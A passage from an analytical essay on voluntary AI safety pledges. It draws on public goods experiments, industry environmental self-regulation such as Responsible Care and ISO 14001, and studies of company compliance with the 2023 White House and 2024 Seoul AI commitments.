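Real treaties differ in so many ways that researchers can rarely isolate the effect of one term. In a laboratory, experimenters can give several groups the same payoffs, change a single rule and measure how many players join and how much they contribute. The players are usually students paid in cash according to the results, so cooperation costs them a little real money.

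### The public goods game

Most of these experiments build on the public goods game, in which players choose how much to contribute to a pool that benefits everyone. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) uses a version in which four players each start a round with 20 points. Every point in the pool gives each player 0.4 points, so a contribution of one point earns the group 1.6 points but returns only 0.4 to the contributor.

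If all four players contribute everything, each finishes the round with 32 points. If one player keeps all 20 points while the others contribute theirs, that player finishes with 44 and the others with 24 each. If nobody contributes, everyone finishes with 20. A player who cares only about money therefore contributes nothing, whatever the others do.

Real players start out more generous than that. In the groups that played this basic game, the average contribution fell from 12.4 points in the first round to 0.7 by the twentieth.

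*Pledge-and-review in the laboratory* (Lippert and Tremewan, 2021) cites Fischbacher and Gächter's explanation for this common decline. Many players are conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as others do. When others give less than they had hoped, they give less in the next round, which disappoints the remaining contributors in turn. Even small cuts can add up to a large decline. If each player gives 86% of the previous round's average, contributions fall from 12.4 to 0.7 in twenty rounds.

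In the basic game, players can respond to a free rider only by contributing less, which also hurts everyone who contributed. When others can see a shortfall, the group may therefore lose far more than the missing points. If companies behave the same way, overlooking one signatory's breach could lead the others to relax their own precautions.

### Joining a group with binding terms

Kosfeld and colleagues added a step before the contributions. Each player first says whether they are willing to join an organisation whose members must pay in all 20 points. The willing players learn how many they are and vote on whether to go ahead, and a single "no" stops the plan. If they go ahead, the members share a cost of 2 points, while outsiders contribute whatever they like. The payoffs are as follows if players without an obligation contribute nothing:

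| Members | Each member receives | Each outsider receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 36 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 |
| 4 | 31.5 | – |

Three members are enough to make the organisation profitable. In the equilibrium that corresponds to the small stable coalitions in treaty models, three players join and the fourth free rides.

The students mostly did not play that way. Eleven groups formed 95 organisations over 20 rounds, and 79 of these included all four players. When exactly three players were willing to join, the organisation went ahead only 23% of the time. When all four were willing, it went ahead 69% of the time, rising to 94% in the last five rounds.

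Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of unequal outcomes. A player who votes no gives up 3.3 points to stop the outsider from finishing with 44. In practice the loss was less than a point, because players without an organisation still contributed 4.2 points each on average and so finished with about 22.5 points rather than 20. In a second version, each point in the pool returned 0.65 points to every player. Membership of a three-player organisation was then worth 38.3 points, compared with about 33.6 for players in groups that had failed to organise. Players still rejected 63% of the three-member organisations, although a veto now meant losing nearly 5 points.

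The chance to organise doubled average contributions in the first version, from 5.0 points to 10.6. In the second, where players were already contributing 12.4 points without an organisation, the rise to 14.1 was not statistically significant. When groups in that version failed to organise, they contributed only 8.5 points. The failed attempt may have made players less willing to cooperate, or the least cooperative groups may have failed most often.

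Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) found that such organisations almost never formed when the group grew from four people to eight or twelve. Group size matters for AI because a pledge among the leading developers could involve four companies or twelve, depending on which ones count as leading.

### Letting players choose how many must join

A minimum participation clause protects members from acting almost alone. In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) let groups of six students set their own clause by voting on how many members an agreement would need. The most popular number became the rule. The players then decided whether to join, while a screen showed how many others had already joined. Each member had to contribute one unit, which in the basic version cost the member 10 experimental dollars and paid 4.5 to every player.

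In half of the sessions every contribution paid this benefit, so the group did best if all six joined. In 72% of rounds, groups chose a rule that required all six to join, and all six then did so 95% of the time. Across all the rules they adopted, an agreement formed in 85% of rounds.

In the other sessions, only the first three contributions paid anything, so three members could produce the full benefit. Each member would then have 13.5 dollars and each outsider 23.5, compared with 10 for everyone if there was no agreement. Agreements formed in only 47.5% of these rounds. Groups adopted a three-member rule 59 times, but the agreement then failed 31 times. In 18 of those failures, the player whose refusal blocked the agreement had voted for the three-member rule. That player may have hoped to be one of the three outsiders and preferred no agreement to membership on those terms.

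In 26% of rounds, groups required all six players to join, even though the last three contributions would be wasted. Members earned the same 13.5 dollars as they would have in a group of three, so the stricter rule only removed the outsiders' advantage.

These results complicate the case for a small pledge among the most dangerous developers, because its members might refuse to carry the burden alone. A rule that requires everyone to join avoids that objection, but it also lets any one company block the agreement.

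### Whether easier terms attract members

The experiments above fixed what each member had to contribute. So did Burger and Kolstad, whose players could only contribute or not. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010) varied the size of the obligation in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* to find out whether easier terms bring in more members.

They worked with groups of ten, and the payoffs matched those of the ten-player example used earlier to explain coalition models, with every amount of effort multiplied by five. A purely selfish player therefore contributes 5 units, and everyone does best if all ten contribute 50. Finus and Maus's theory says that halving the obligation should raise membership from three to six. Five sets of ten-player groups each played under a different rule:

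| Rule | Members predicted | Average members | Average contribution per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition, everyone chooses freely | – | – | 12.3 |
| Members do what is best for them jointly | 3 | 3.50 | 12.1 |
| Members do half as much | 6 | 3.22 | 8.5 |
| Members each propose a minimum and the lowest binds them | 3 | 5.07 | 14.8 |
| All ten must take part and the lowest proposal binds them | – | 10 | 22.1 |

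When the obligation was halved, membership fell slightly, from 3.50 to 3.22. With fewer members, each contributing less, the average contribution fell from 12.1 to 8.5. The theory had predicted that the average contribution would rise from 8 to 11.

This is direct evidence against the claim that modest terms attract enough extra members to make up for their weakness, but the experiment's design put modest terms at a disadvantage. Members had to contribute exactly the required amount. In a coalition of three under the half-strength rule, that amount was 7.5 units, while players in the groups without a coalition voluntarily gave 12.3. A generous player could therefore do more for the group by staying out. The White House commitments, by contrast, set only a minimum, which companies could exceed.

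When members could set their own minimum contribution, participation rose to about five members, and contributions rose too. Members proposed minimums only after learning how many others had joined, so they could join without risking a heavy obligation in a small group. The lowest proposal then bound every member, so anyone who wanted a lower minimum could get it by proposing it.

There was a trade-off between stringency and participation in these self-governing coalitions. Larger coalitions agreed on a smaller share of what would have been best for them jointly, and that share was close to the highest that a coalition of their size can sustain in theory. Players were also less likely to join after a round with a demanding minimum. Among those who did join, 65% of contributions matched the minimum exactly.

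Groups did best when everyone had to take part. Some groups raised their common minimum round after round until it reached the ideal level, while others stalled because one or two players kept proposing low figures. Dannenberg and colleagues drew a gloomier conclusion in their later article, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014). They found that letting members set the terms raised participation, but that voluntary coalitions still achieved less than compulsory ones.

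Changing the voting rule does not easily avoid this trade-off. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) compared coalitions whose members set their commitment by unanimity, a qualified majority or a simple majority. The required majority affected how deep and broad the coalitions were, but had no significant effect on the players' overall welfare.

### Members who join and then cheat

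In all of these coalitions, members automatically did what they had agreed to do. In *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions* (McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues, 2008), members could break their agreement, which makes the experiment the closest laboratory test of an agreement that continues despite breaches.

In each round, ten students decided whether to promise one unit of a product that cost 7 experimental dollars to make and paid 3 to every player. If enough of them promised, the agreement took effect, and each member then chose whether to deliver. A member who didn't deliver saved 7 dollars but lost the 3 that their own unit would have paid them, a net gain of 4. They also faced an 80% chance of an audit and a fine of 6, an expected loss of 4.80, so keeping the promise left a member 0.80 better off on average. Each member also paid 8.08 for enforcement.

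With that charge, an agreement needed at least six members to be worth joining, so the experimenters set the threshold at six in one version and ten in another. For comparison, they ran two versions in which members could not cheat. One had the original cost of 7 and a threshold of three. The other had a cost of 15.08, equal to the production and enforcement costs combined, and a threshold of six.

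| Could members cheat? | Members needed | Agreement formed | Average members when formed | Promises kept | Units per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, low cost | 3 | 96% | 4.3 | 100% | 4.10 |
| No, high cost | 6 | 62% | 6.2 | 100% | 3.81 |
| Yes | 6 | 54% | 6.7 | 68% | 2.46 |
| Yes | 10 | 88% | 10 | 71% | 6.31 |

With a threshold of six members, cheating cut output by about a third, from 3.81 units to 2.46, compared with a version that had the same costs and threshold but no cheating. In rounds when the agreement took effect, members who kept their promises earned 7.67 dollars, slightly less than the 8 they would have received without an agreement. The difference was too small to be statistically reliable, but honest members had gained nothing from their effort.

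The ten-member agreement gives the strongest laboratory support for tolerating imperfect compliance. Its members broke 29% of their promises, yet it produced 6.31 units per round, compared with 3.81 from a six-member agreement that had the same cost per unit and that everybody kept. Much of the difference arose because players were more willing to start an agreement that included everyone. But even when both agreements took effect, ten unreliable members produced more than about six reliable ones, 7.1 units compared with 6.2.

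The players gained less from the wider agreement than one might expect from these figures. Counting the rounds in which no agreement formed, they earned an average of about 14.2 dollars in the ten-member version and 13.7 in the six-member version without cheating. Members of the wider agreement paid for enforcement whether or not they kept their promises, and those the auditor caught also paid fines. For a safety pledge, the extra output may matter more than the members' earnings, because most of the people the pledge protects are not members.

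Cheaters stayed in the agreement but still faced fines, so this isn't evidence for ignoring breaches. The auditor checked four out of five members and fined every cheater it caught. Breaches also had little chance to spread. Audits and fines were private, and the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, so nobody could hold a grudge against a particular cheater. If the same ten players had watched one another break promises for thirteen rounds, conditional cooperators might have stopped delivering too.

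The six-member version shows some sign of such a decline even without public breaches. Output was lower in the last four rounds than in the first four, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. McEvoy and colleagues concluded that agreements may need stricter enforcement than theory suggests, and perhaps full participation.

The experiment also qualifies the findings about fairness and group size. An agreement that needed only three members out of ten formed almost every time, although it let most players benefit without joining. Groups of ten could also reach full participation, whereas Detemple and Kosfeld found that groups of eight and twelve rarely organised. The way people join may explain part of the difference. McEvoy and colleagues announced the threshold in advance and showed players in real time how many others had joined. In Kosfeld and colleagues' original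 game, players had to volunteer without seeing the others' choices, then vote unanimously to go ahead.

Parties other than an outside auditor can also enforce commitments. McEvoy (2012) let members and outsiders pay to punish one another. Free-riding outsiders punished members for breaking their commitments as often as fellow members did. Competitors that promised nothing might likewise criticize an AI company for breaking a pledge it had signed, which would give companies another reason not to sign.

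### Grading pledges and vetoing them

Under the Paris Agreement, countries set their own targets and the others review them. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested whether such reviews make people contribute more. Five students each held 5 cheap chips worth €0.10 and 15 expensive ones worth €1, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each player. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each player lost €20. Each chip beyond 50 cut the chance of that loss by two percentage points. Beyond 50, an expensive chip was therefore worth €2.25 to the group but only €0.45 to the player who gave up €1 to contribute it.

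Each group chose a collective target. The players then announced individual pledges and contributed in two stages. Nothing forced them to keep their pledges. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). Some groups graded after the pledges, some between the two contribution stages and some at the end.

In every version, average pledges fell short of the target and average contributions fell short of the pledges. Grading led players to promise more but had no clear effect on what they gave. Groups that knew the grades would come at the end showed the largest difference, contributing 19% more than groups without grades. With so few groups, a difference of that size could be due to chance. If the effect was real, it was worthwhile, since it cut the average risk of the €20 loss from 84% to 62%.

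Players who promised little almost always gave little, but those who promised a lot sometimes kept their word and sometimes gave hardly anything. When graders had seen only the pledges, they gave better marks for higher ones. Once they had also seen the contributions, they marked down players who had promised a lot and failed to deliver. An AI company that expects reviewers to react this way might prefer to promise less, which would improve its compliance record without making anyone safer.

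Each group played for money only once, so a bad grade had no consequences afterwards. Companies under a standing pledge would face the same reviewers again, along with customers and regulators who read the reviews. The experiment may therefore understate how much repeated review can do.

In Lippert and Tremewan's game, two players each have 12 points and pledge some of them to a pool that pays each player 0.75 points for every point contributed. The players then review both pledges, and either can veto them. If both accept, the pledges take effect automatically. If either refuses, nobody contributes, and in the simplest version both keep their 12 points.

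Suppose one player pledges all 12 points and the other only 6. The deal would give the generous player 13.5 points and the other 19.5. If the generous player refuses it, they lose 1.5 points and the other loses 7.5, so they can punish a low pledge at little loss to themselves. A generous player also risks nothing by making a high pledge first. In theory, selfish players in this version should pledge almost nothing, but real players cooperated more with the veto than without it. The improvement lasted for all twenty repetitions, without the usual decline in cooperation.

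Players were more forgiving in another version, where a random draw after the pledges decided whether each would receive 6 or 18 points if the vote failed. They accepted more deals that helped their partner but left themselves worse off, and they were less likely to refuse a worthwhile deal to punish a low pledge. Cooperation was still higher than without a veto, but lower than in the simplest version. Lippert and Tremewan suggest that people used the uncertainty as an excuse for giving little and accepted the same excuse from their partners.

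The players forgave low offers rather than broken promises, but the same mechanism could apply to both. Companies disagree about how dangerous their models are, and that uncertainty can serve as an excuse for a weak promise or a missed one. With two players, the veto penalizes only the one who offered too little. It would be harder to use in a group of ten, where it would also undo the pledges of everyone who had offered enough.

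With both vetoes and grades, each player still sets an individual pledge. Dannenberg and colleagues' rule instead creates a common commitment, in which the lowest proposal binds all ten players. It raised contributions from 12.3 units to 22.1. The most reluctant player sets the standard for the group, but the others can propose more without worrying about doing more than their share, because a higher figure applies only if everyone has to match it.

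### From students to AI companies

The experiments are most useful for testing the reasoning behind an argument. Students in a laboratory know the exact payoffs, see how many others have joined and play by rules a few pages long. If halving an obligation fails to attract members under those conditions, drafters of an AI pledge should not assume that it will attract companies. The difference in cooperation between two rules is also more reliable than the level under either, because the same kind of people played under both.

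The number of players also supports the comparison. A group of four or ten is a poor stand-in for the nearly 200 countries whose negotiations economists often use these games to study, but it is much closer to the number of frontier developers.

The small sums weaken some findings more than others. In McEvoy and colleagues' enforcement experiment, ten experimental dollars were worth one US dollar, so a student who cheated gave up an expected 8 cents. Almost a third of members cheated, but we can infer little from this about how a company would respond to a fine of millions that its lawyers had calculated in advance. Companies might comply more reliably with a well-designed penalty, but they might also put far more effort into avoiding detection.

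Resentment of free riders may also weaken when acting on it costs more. A student who vetoes an unequal deal loses about the price of a coffee, whereas a company's directors answer to shareholders for the profits they turn down. Still, governments have made similar complaints when much more was at stake. Kosfeld and colleagues note that after the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, Australia's environment minister doubted that it could succeed without the Americans, and a Dutch government advisory council later cited the absence of large countries as a reason not to follow Kyoto too closely.

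Like the treaty models, these games leave out the possibility that an outsider takes customers from members, so they probably make joining look easier than it would be for a company whose rival stays out. In most of them, the outcome also depends on total contributions, so their results may not apply to risks that depend on the least careful developer.

Students also had many chances to learn. The groups in Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment played twenty rounds in about two hours and became steadily better at organising. AI companies and governments have made only about one major pledge a year since 2023, and the technology changes between pledges.

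## Voluntary environmental programmes run by industries

Laboratory players risk a few dollars, but researchers have also measured the results of voluntary promises made by companies with real profits at stake. Since the late 1980s, trade associations in several polluting industries have asked their members to do more for the environment than the law requires. These programmes are much like the AI pledges because competing firms join by choice, and outsiders can see what a firm promises far more easily than what it does.

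### A good name that members share

The political scientists Potoski and Prakash describe a voluntary environmental programme as a club. In economics, a club provides something that many members can share but outsiders can be kept from using, such as a private swimming pool. An environmental programme provides a good reputation. Everyone benefits from cleaner air, but only members can use the programme's name with customers, regulators and neighbours. Joining can therefore be worth the cost even to a firm that cares only about profit.

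The founders of a club decide how strict its standard is and how firmly to check that members meet it. A strict standard makes the club's name more valuable but puts off firms that would find the standard expensive to meet. Weak checks let members use the name without meeting the standard.

A small example shows who gains from weak checks. Suppose a firm in a clean line of business expects to lose 6 units a year to lawsuits, protests and inspections, and a firm in a dirty one expects to lose 20. Outsiders can't see either firm's precautions, only whether it belongs to the programme, and membership halves these losses. The precautions would cost the clean firm 1 unit and the dirty firm 6.

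- If nobody checks, the dirty firm joins, skips the precautions and gains 10. The clean firm takes them and gains 2.
- If checks are reliable, the dirty firm has to take the precautions. It still gains 4, so it joins and improves.
- If checks are reliable and the standard is twice as costly to meet, the dirty firm would lose 2 by joining and stays out. The clean firm still gains 1.

Weak checks can also drive out the better firm. If outsiders learn that some members do nothing, the programme's name might reduce losses by only a tenth. The clean firm would then leave, because membership would cost it 1 and save it only 0.6, while the dirty firm would still save 2 at no cost.

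Economists call it adverse selection when a programme draws in the firms with the most to hide, and moral hazard when members relax after joining. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, distinguishes firms that stay outside and do nothing from "laggards" that join and do nothing. The distinction matters for a safety pledge because the public can learn something about a firm from its decision to stay out, whereas a laggard gets the same credit as members that keep their promises.

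### Responsible Care before outside checks

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. Firms had to keep reducing pollution, but each could decide by how much, and they assessed their own progress. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it expelled nobody for falling short.

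King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the chemicals that American factories report releasing. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous chemical counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least dangerous. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

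Firms were more likely to be members if they polluted more than others in their sector, belonged to a dirtier sector, were large, or had a well-known name. Large and well-known firms had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join over time or clean ones were leaving, so the membership did not unravel as in the example above.

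Members also improved more slowly than non-members relative to their branch of the industry. Before 1990, the two groups had reduced their total emissions at similar rates. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards firms outside it. If so, some of the non-members' improvement was a benefit of the programme, but comparing the two groups makes the programme look less effective because of it.

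The evidence that membership itself slowed improvement is weaker. When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms, members' slower relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. It is safer to conclude only that Responsible Care did not make its members improve faster.

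### Separating the programme from the firms that joined

If firms with stubborn pollution problems are the ones that join, they may improve slowly for reasons unrelated to the programme. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to account for this by relying on the rule that a company joins with all its plants. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join, which would also bring in its Louisiana plant for reasons unconnected with pollution in Louisiana. They could then compare the Louisiana plant with similar plants owned by non-members.

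In the study's early version, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In several of its analyses, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7–9%, enough to cancel more than a year of the average decline. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The difference between versions is a reason not to rely on the exact figure, but neither version found an average benefit.

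Their method assumes that a company's plants don't learn from one another. If the New Jersey plant found a cheap way to cut pollution and the Louisiana plant copied it, the comparison would give a wrong estimate of membership's effect. Statistical checks can detect some failures of this assumption but can't rule them all out.

The same researchers found a better result for safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by roughly two-thirds. The researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, define these as work-related accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

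The two results are consistent if the programme mainly helped firms do what was already in their interest. An explosion injures a firm's own workers and stops production, so managers have good reason to use advice on preventing one, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. King and Lenox note that sharing good practice works best when the practice also benefits the firm that adopts it. In AI, a developer loses a valuable asset if someone steals its model, so a lenient pledge may do more to improve security against theft than to make developers keep promises to delay a release.

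Researchers still disagree about how well voluntary programmes work in general. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some find them quite effective, while others find them ineffective or even counterproductive.

### Programmes that can expel members

If unpunished breaches attract poor performers, a programme that expels members should attract better ones. Lenox and Jennifer Nash tested this in 2003 by comparing four trade association programmes. Firms that polluted more were more likely to join when the association posed no real threat of expulsion, but a programme with a real threat could avoid this problem. Four programmes in four industries are a small sample, and the industries differ in other ways that might affect who joins.

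The programmes varied a great deal in how they checked and punished members. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, describes how they stood in about 2000:

| Programme | Industry | Outside checks | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Chemical manufacturing | Optional | Pressure from other members |
| Responsible Distribution Process | Chemical distribution | Compulsory | Expulsion |
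| Sustainable Forestry Initiative | Forestry and paper | Optional | Expulsion |
| Encouraging Environmental Excellence | Textiles | None | None |

The chemical distributors' association used its power to expel members. In 1992, it suspended several companies that had missed the self-assessment deadline, and all later met the requirements and rejoined. In 1995, it ended three companies' memberships for refusing to submit their policies for outside review. It ended nine more memberships after it began requiring on-site inspections.

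If inspectors found a company's management system deficient, the distributors' association gave it a year to fix the problems, rather than expelling it, and required it to pay for a second inspection. By April 2000, inspectors had checked more than 120 companies and asked three to make fixes and be inspected again. The association tolerated poor results for a limited time, but it would not keep a member that refused to be checked. A safety pledge could copy this rule to let companies admit shortfalls without letting others hide theirs.

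The distributors could adopt strict rules because their suppliers wanted them to. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check the firms that distributed their products, and some manufacturers stopped using distributors that did not meet the criteria. A distributor that left its association to avoid an inspection therefore risked losing business. The manufacturers faced no such pressure when they policed one another. Nash concludes that such programmes may work best when large, well-known companies impose them on their trading partners.

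### A favourable case: ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard from the International Organization for Standardization. To be certified, a company must set environmental goals, assign responsibility for them, keep records and pass an outside audit. Like Responsible Care, the standard does not specify how much a company may pollute.

Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with environmental law. In another study of more than 3,000 facilities, they found that certified facilities reduced their pollution more than others, after accounting for earlier emissions and compliance records. The audits seem to have had some effect even though their findings did not have to be made public.

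Facilities that seek certification may already have been planning to improve, and statistical adjustments can remove only part of that difference. But ISO 14001 and the early Responsible Care had similarly flexible standards, and only ISO 14001 had outsiders check that members met them. Its better results are therefore some evidence that a lenient standard can help if someone verifies compliance.

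Responsible Care later moved in the same direction. In 2002, after Lenox presented further research, an industry representative replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, every member had to obtain independent certification (*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). The poor results on pollution predate that rule, so they are evidence about membership without required certification and can't settle how well the certified programme works.

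Certification also has limits. Nash points out that the optional reviews of the 1990s checked whether a company had a documented plan for a chemical spill in transit, but not whether the plan was effective. Auditors of AI safety tests would face the same difficulty.

### Preparing for regulation or putting it off

Defenders of lenient programmes can reply that comparing emissions over a few years misses the programmes' main benefit, which is that firms adapt more easily to binding rules if they have already appointed staff, kept records and got used to inspections. A study of 16 medium-sized Responsible Care members, summarised by Nash, partly supports this view. Some firms changed little inside their own plants, but all 16 had set up systems to check the safety of the companies that carried their chemicals. The US Coast Guard later accepted the programme's security code as one way for waterside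 plants to comply with a 2002 federal law.

Responsible Care also shows that a lenient programme can become stricter. Its members had no deadline for adopting the codes until 1996, when the board set one for the end of 1999. The association began to require public performance goals in 1998 and voted to rank members on some measures in 2000. Outside evidence seems to have helped. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal report that credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. But 16 years passed between the programme's launch and compulsory certification.

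Firms may also use a programme to prevent binding rules. The chemical association openly argued that self-regulation could reduce pollution more cheaply than government rules. According to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, Givel used confidential industry documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort meant to prevent regulation. A firm can prepare for regulation while lobbying against it, so the two accounts may both be right, though the preparation is worth much less if the lobbying succeeds.

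The American nuclear industry shows how a voluntary body can work alongside a regulator. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, power companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. In a detailed study, Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care lacked this threat from an informed outsider. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had also argued that chemical companies' self-regulation would work better if outside parties took part.

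### Where AI developers resemble chemical firms

AI developers face the same basic problem as the chemical firms, because an accident at one company could bring restrictions on all of them. They also choose many of their own safety targets and know far more than outsiders about whether they meet them. Under these conditions, a careless company has the most to gain from a shared good reputation, and if the group overlooks its breaches, it benefits from the reputation of the other members.

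Leading AI developers' reputations are less closely tied together than those of firms in the industries that tend to adopt environmental codes. Nash observes that these codes tend to appear in industries that sell to other manufacturers, where the public can't tell one firm from another. Leading AI developers are well known and sell directly to the public, so reporters and customers can single out a company that breaks its word. A pledge therefore does less to shield such a company from criticism. Careful developers also have less reason to police the others, because they can build reputations of their own.

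Responsible Care had at least 130 members, so a poor performer could hide among them more easily than it could among ten AI companies. The nuclear power industry is closer to AI in number of companies, but regulation limited competition between its companies, while AI developers compete fiercely. Competition law also restricts how far rivals can punish one another. Robert Pitofsky, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned in *Self-Regulation and Antitrust* that courts would not accept self-regulation designed to exclude innovative rivals, though he thought clear and fair procedures could help prevent such abuse. An outside auditor who applies published criteria is therefore a safer judge of a breach than a committee of competitors.

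The largest difference between Responsible Care and the AI commitments is how much outsiders can measure. American law required chemical plants to report their toxic releases whether or not they had joined Responsible Care, and researchers used those reports to discover that membership was not making firms cleaner. AI companies' compliance scores are based mainly on what the companies choose to publish. No comparable record covers both signatories and non-signatories, so an AI pledge could fail as Responsible Care did in its first decade without anyone being able to show it.

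## How far companies kept the 2023 and 2024 pledges

Researchers have examined AI companies' compliance most thoroughly for the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024.

### What companies promised the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. All sixteen accepted essentially the same eight commitments, which ranged from testing models for dangerous abilities to labelling AI-generated images.

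The White House text gave companies considerable discretion. They promised only to "work toward" sharing information about risks. Their tests had to cover biological and cyber dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and they would publish the results "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". There are good reasons for such exceptions, since a detailed report on the pathogen information a model can provide could help an attacker, but each company decided for itself when an exception applied.

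The commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect. A later administration rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI but did not undo the commitments.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to staff who need it. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, 480 answers in all. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

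Evidence counted only if the company itself had published it by the end of 2024. A "no" therefore means that no adequate public evidence was found, and the company may have kept the promise in private. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything.

The mean score was 53.3% (54% in the abstract of the conference version), and the median was 50%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

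The table regroups the detailed scores published by Wang and colleagues according to when companies signed. Apple counts only in the first column.

| Commitment | All 16 companies | Signed July 2023 (7) | Signed September 2023 (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| Public reports on models | 64% | 76% | 61% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 71% | 41% |
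| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 75% | 38% |
| Testing by people who try to make models misbehave | 35% | 57% | 21% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 43% | 33% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 71% | 6% |
| Security of model weights | 23% | 38% | 13% |
| All 30 questions | 53% | 69% | 45% |

The study reports two average scores for the security of model weights, 17% and 23%. They differ because the detailed table gives Palantir full marks, while the text lists it among eleven companies that scored zero. If Palantir scored zero, the average is 17%, the second group's average falls from 13% to zero, and the overall mean drops by less than one percentage point.

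Companies scored highest on the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images, but half of the sixteen made no audio or image models and received full marks automatically. Without that commitment, the mean score falls to about 47%.

Eight companies scored zero on rewarding people who report flaws, and those zeros are better evidence of broken promises than the zeros on securing model weights. A company has some reason to keep its security measures secret, because the details could help a thief. It has no such reason to hide a reward scheme, which only works if people know about it.

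Companies judged themselves more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing information that was not already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for finding security flaws but did not say that they covered its AI systems.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on sharing information with government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. Since the study's cut-off, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to exchange information on threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating of leading AI companies. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had exchanged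 such information, but it did not say which companies had shared what.

### Whether a wider pledge meant weaker compliance

The seven July signatories averaged 69.0% and the eight September signatories 44.6%. This gap does not show that adding members reduces compliance. Wang and colleagues measured each company only once, more than a year after both groups had signed, so they cannot tell whether the first seven began doing less when the other eight joined.

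The paper's explanation is that the July 2023 signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Inflection's score supports this, because it signed in July 2023 but scored only 36.7%, below the average for the September group. The other six July signatories, all members of the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024, averaged 74.4%. A company's type therefore predicts its score better than its signing date does.

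Some of the promises were also a poor fit for the later signatories. Protecting model weights is barely relevant to a company that largely builds products on other companies' models. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to each company or to its role in the industry, much as Gilligan proposed different limits for different countries.

If every "yes" counts equally, the wider pledge has the higher total. The first seven companies earned 145 and the nine later signatories added 111, though 31 of the 111 came from the labelling commitment, which many companies met automatically. Nobody knows how many of the 256 practices would have existed without the pledge. Early signatories had some in place before they signed, and market pressure encourages others, such as describing what a new model can do, on which all sixteen companies scored.

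### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine of them had already signed the White House text: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, China's Zhipu (now called Z.ai), and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025.

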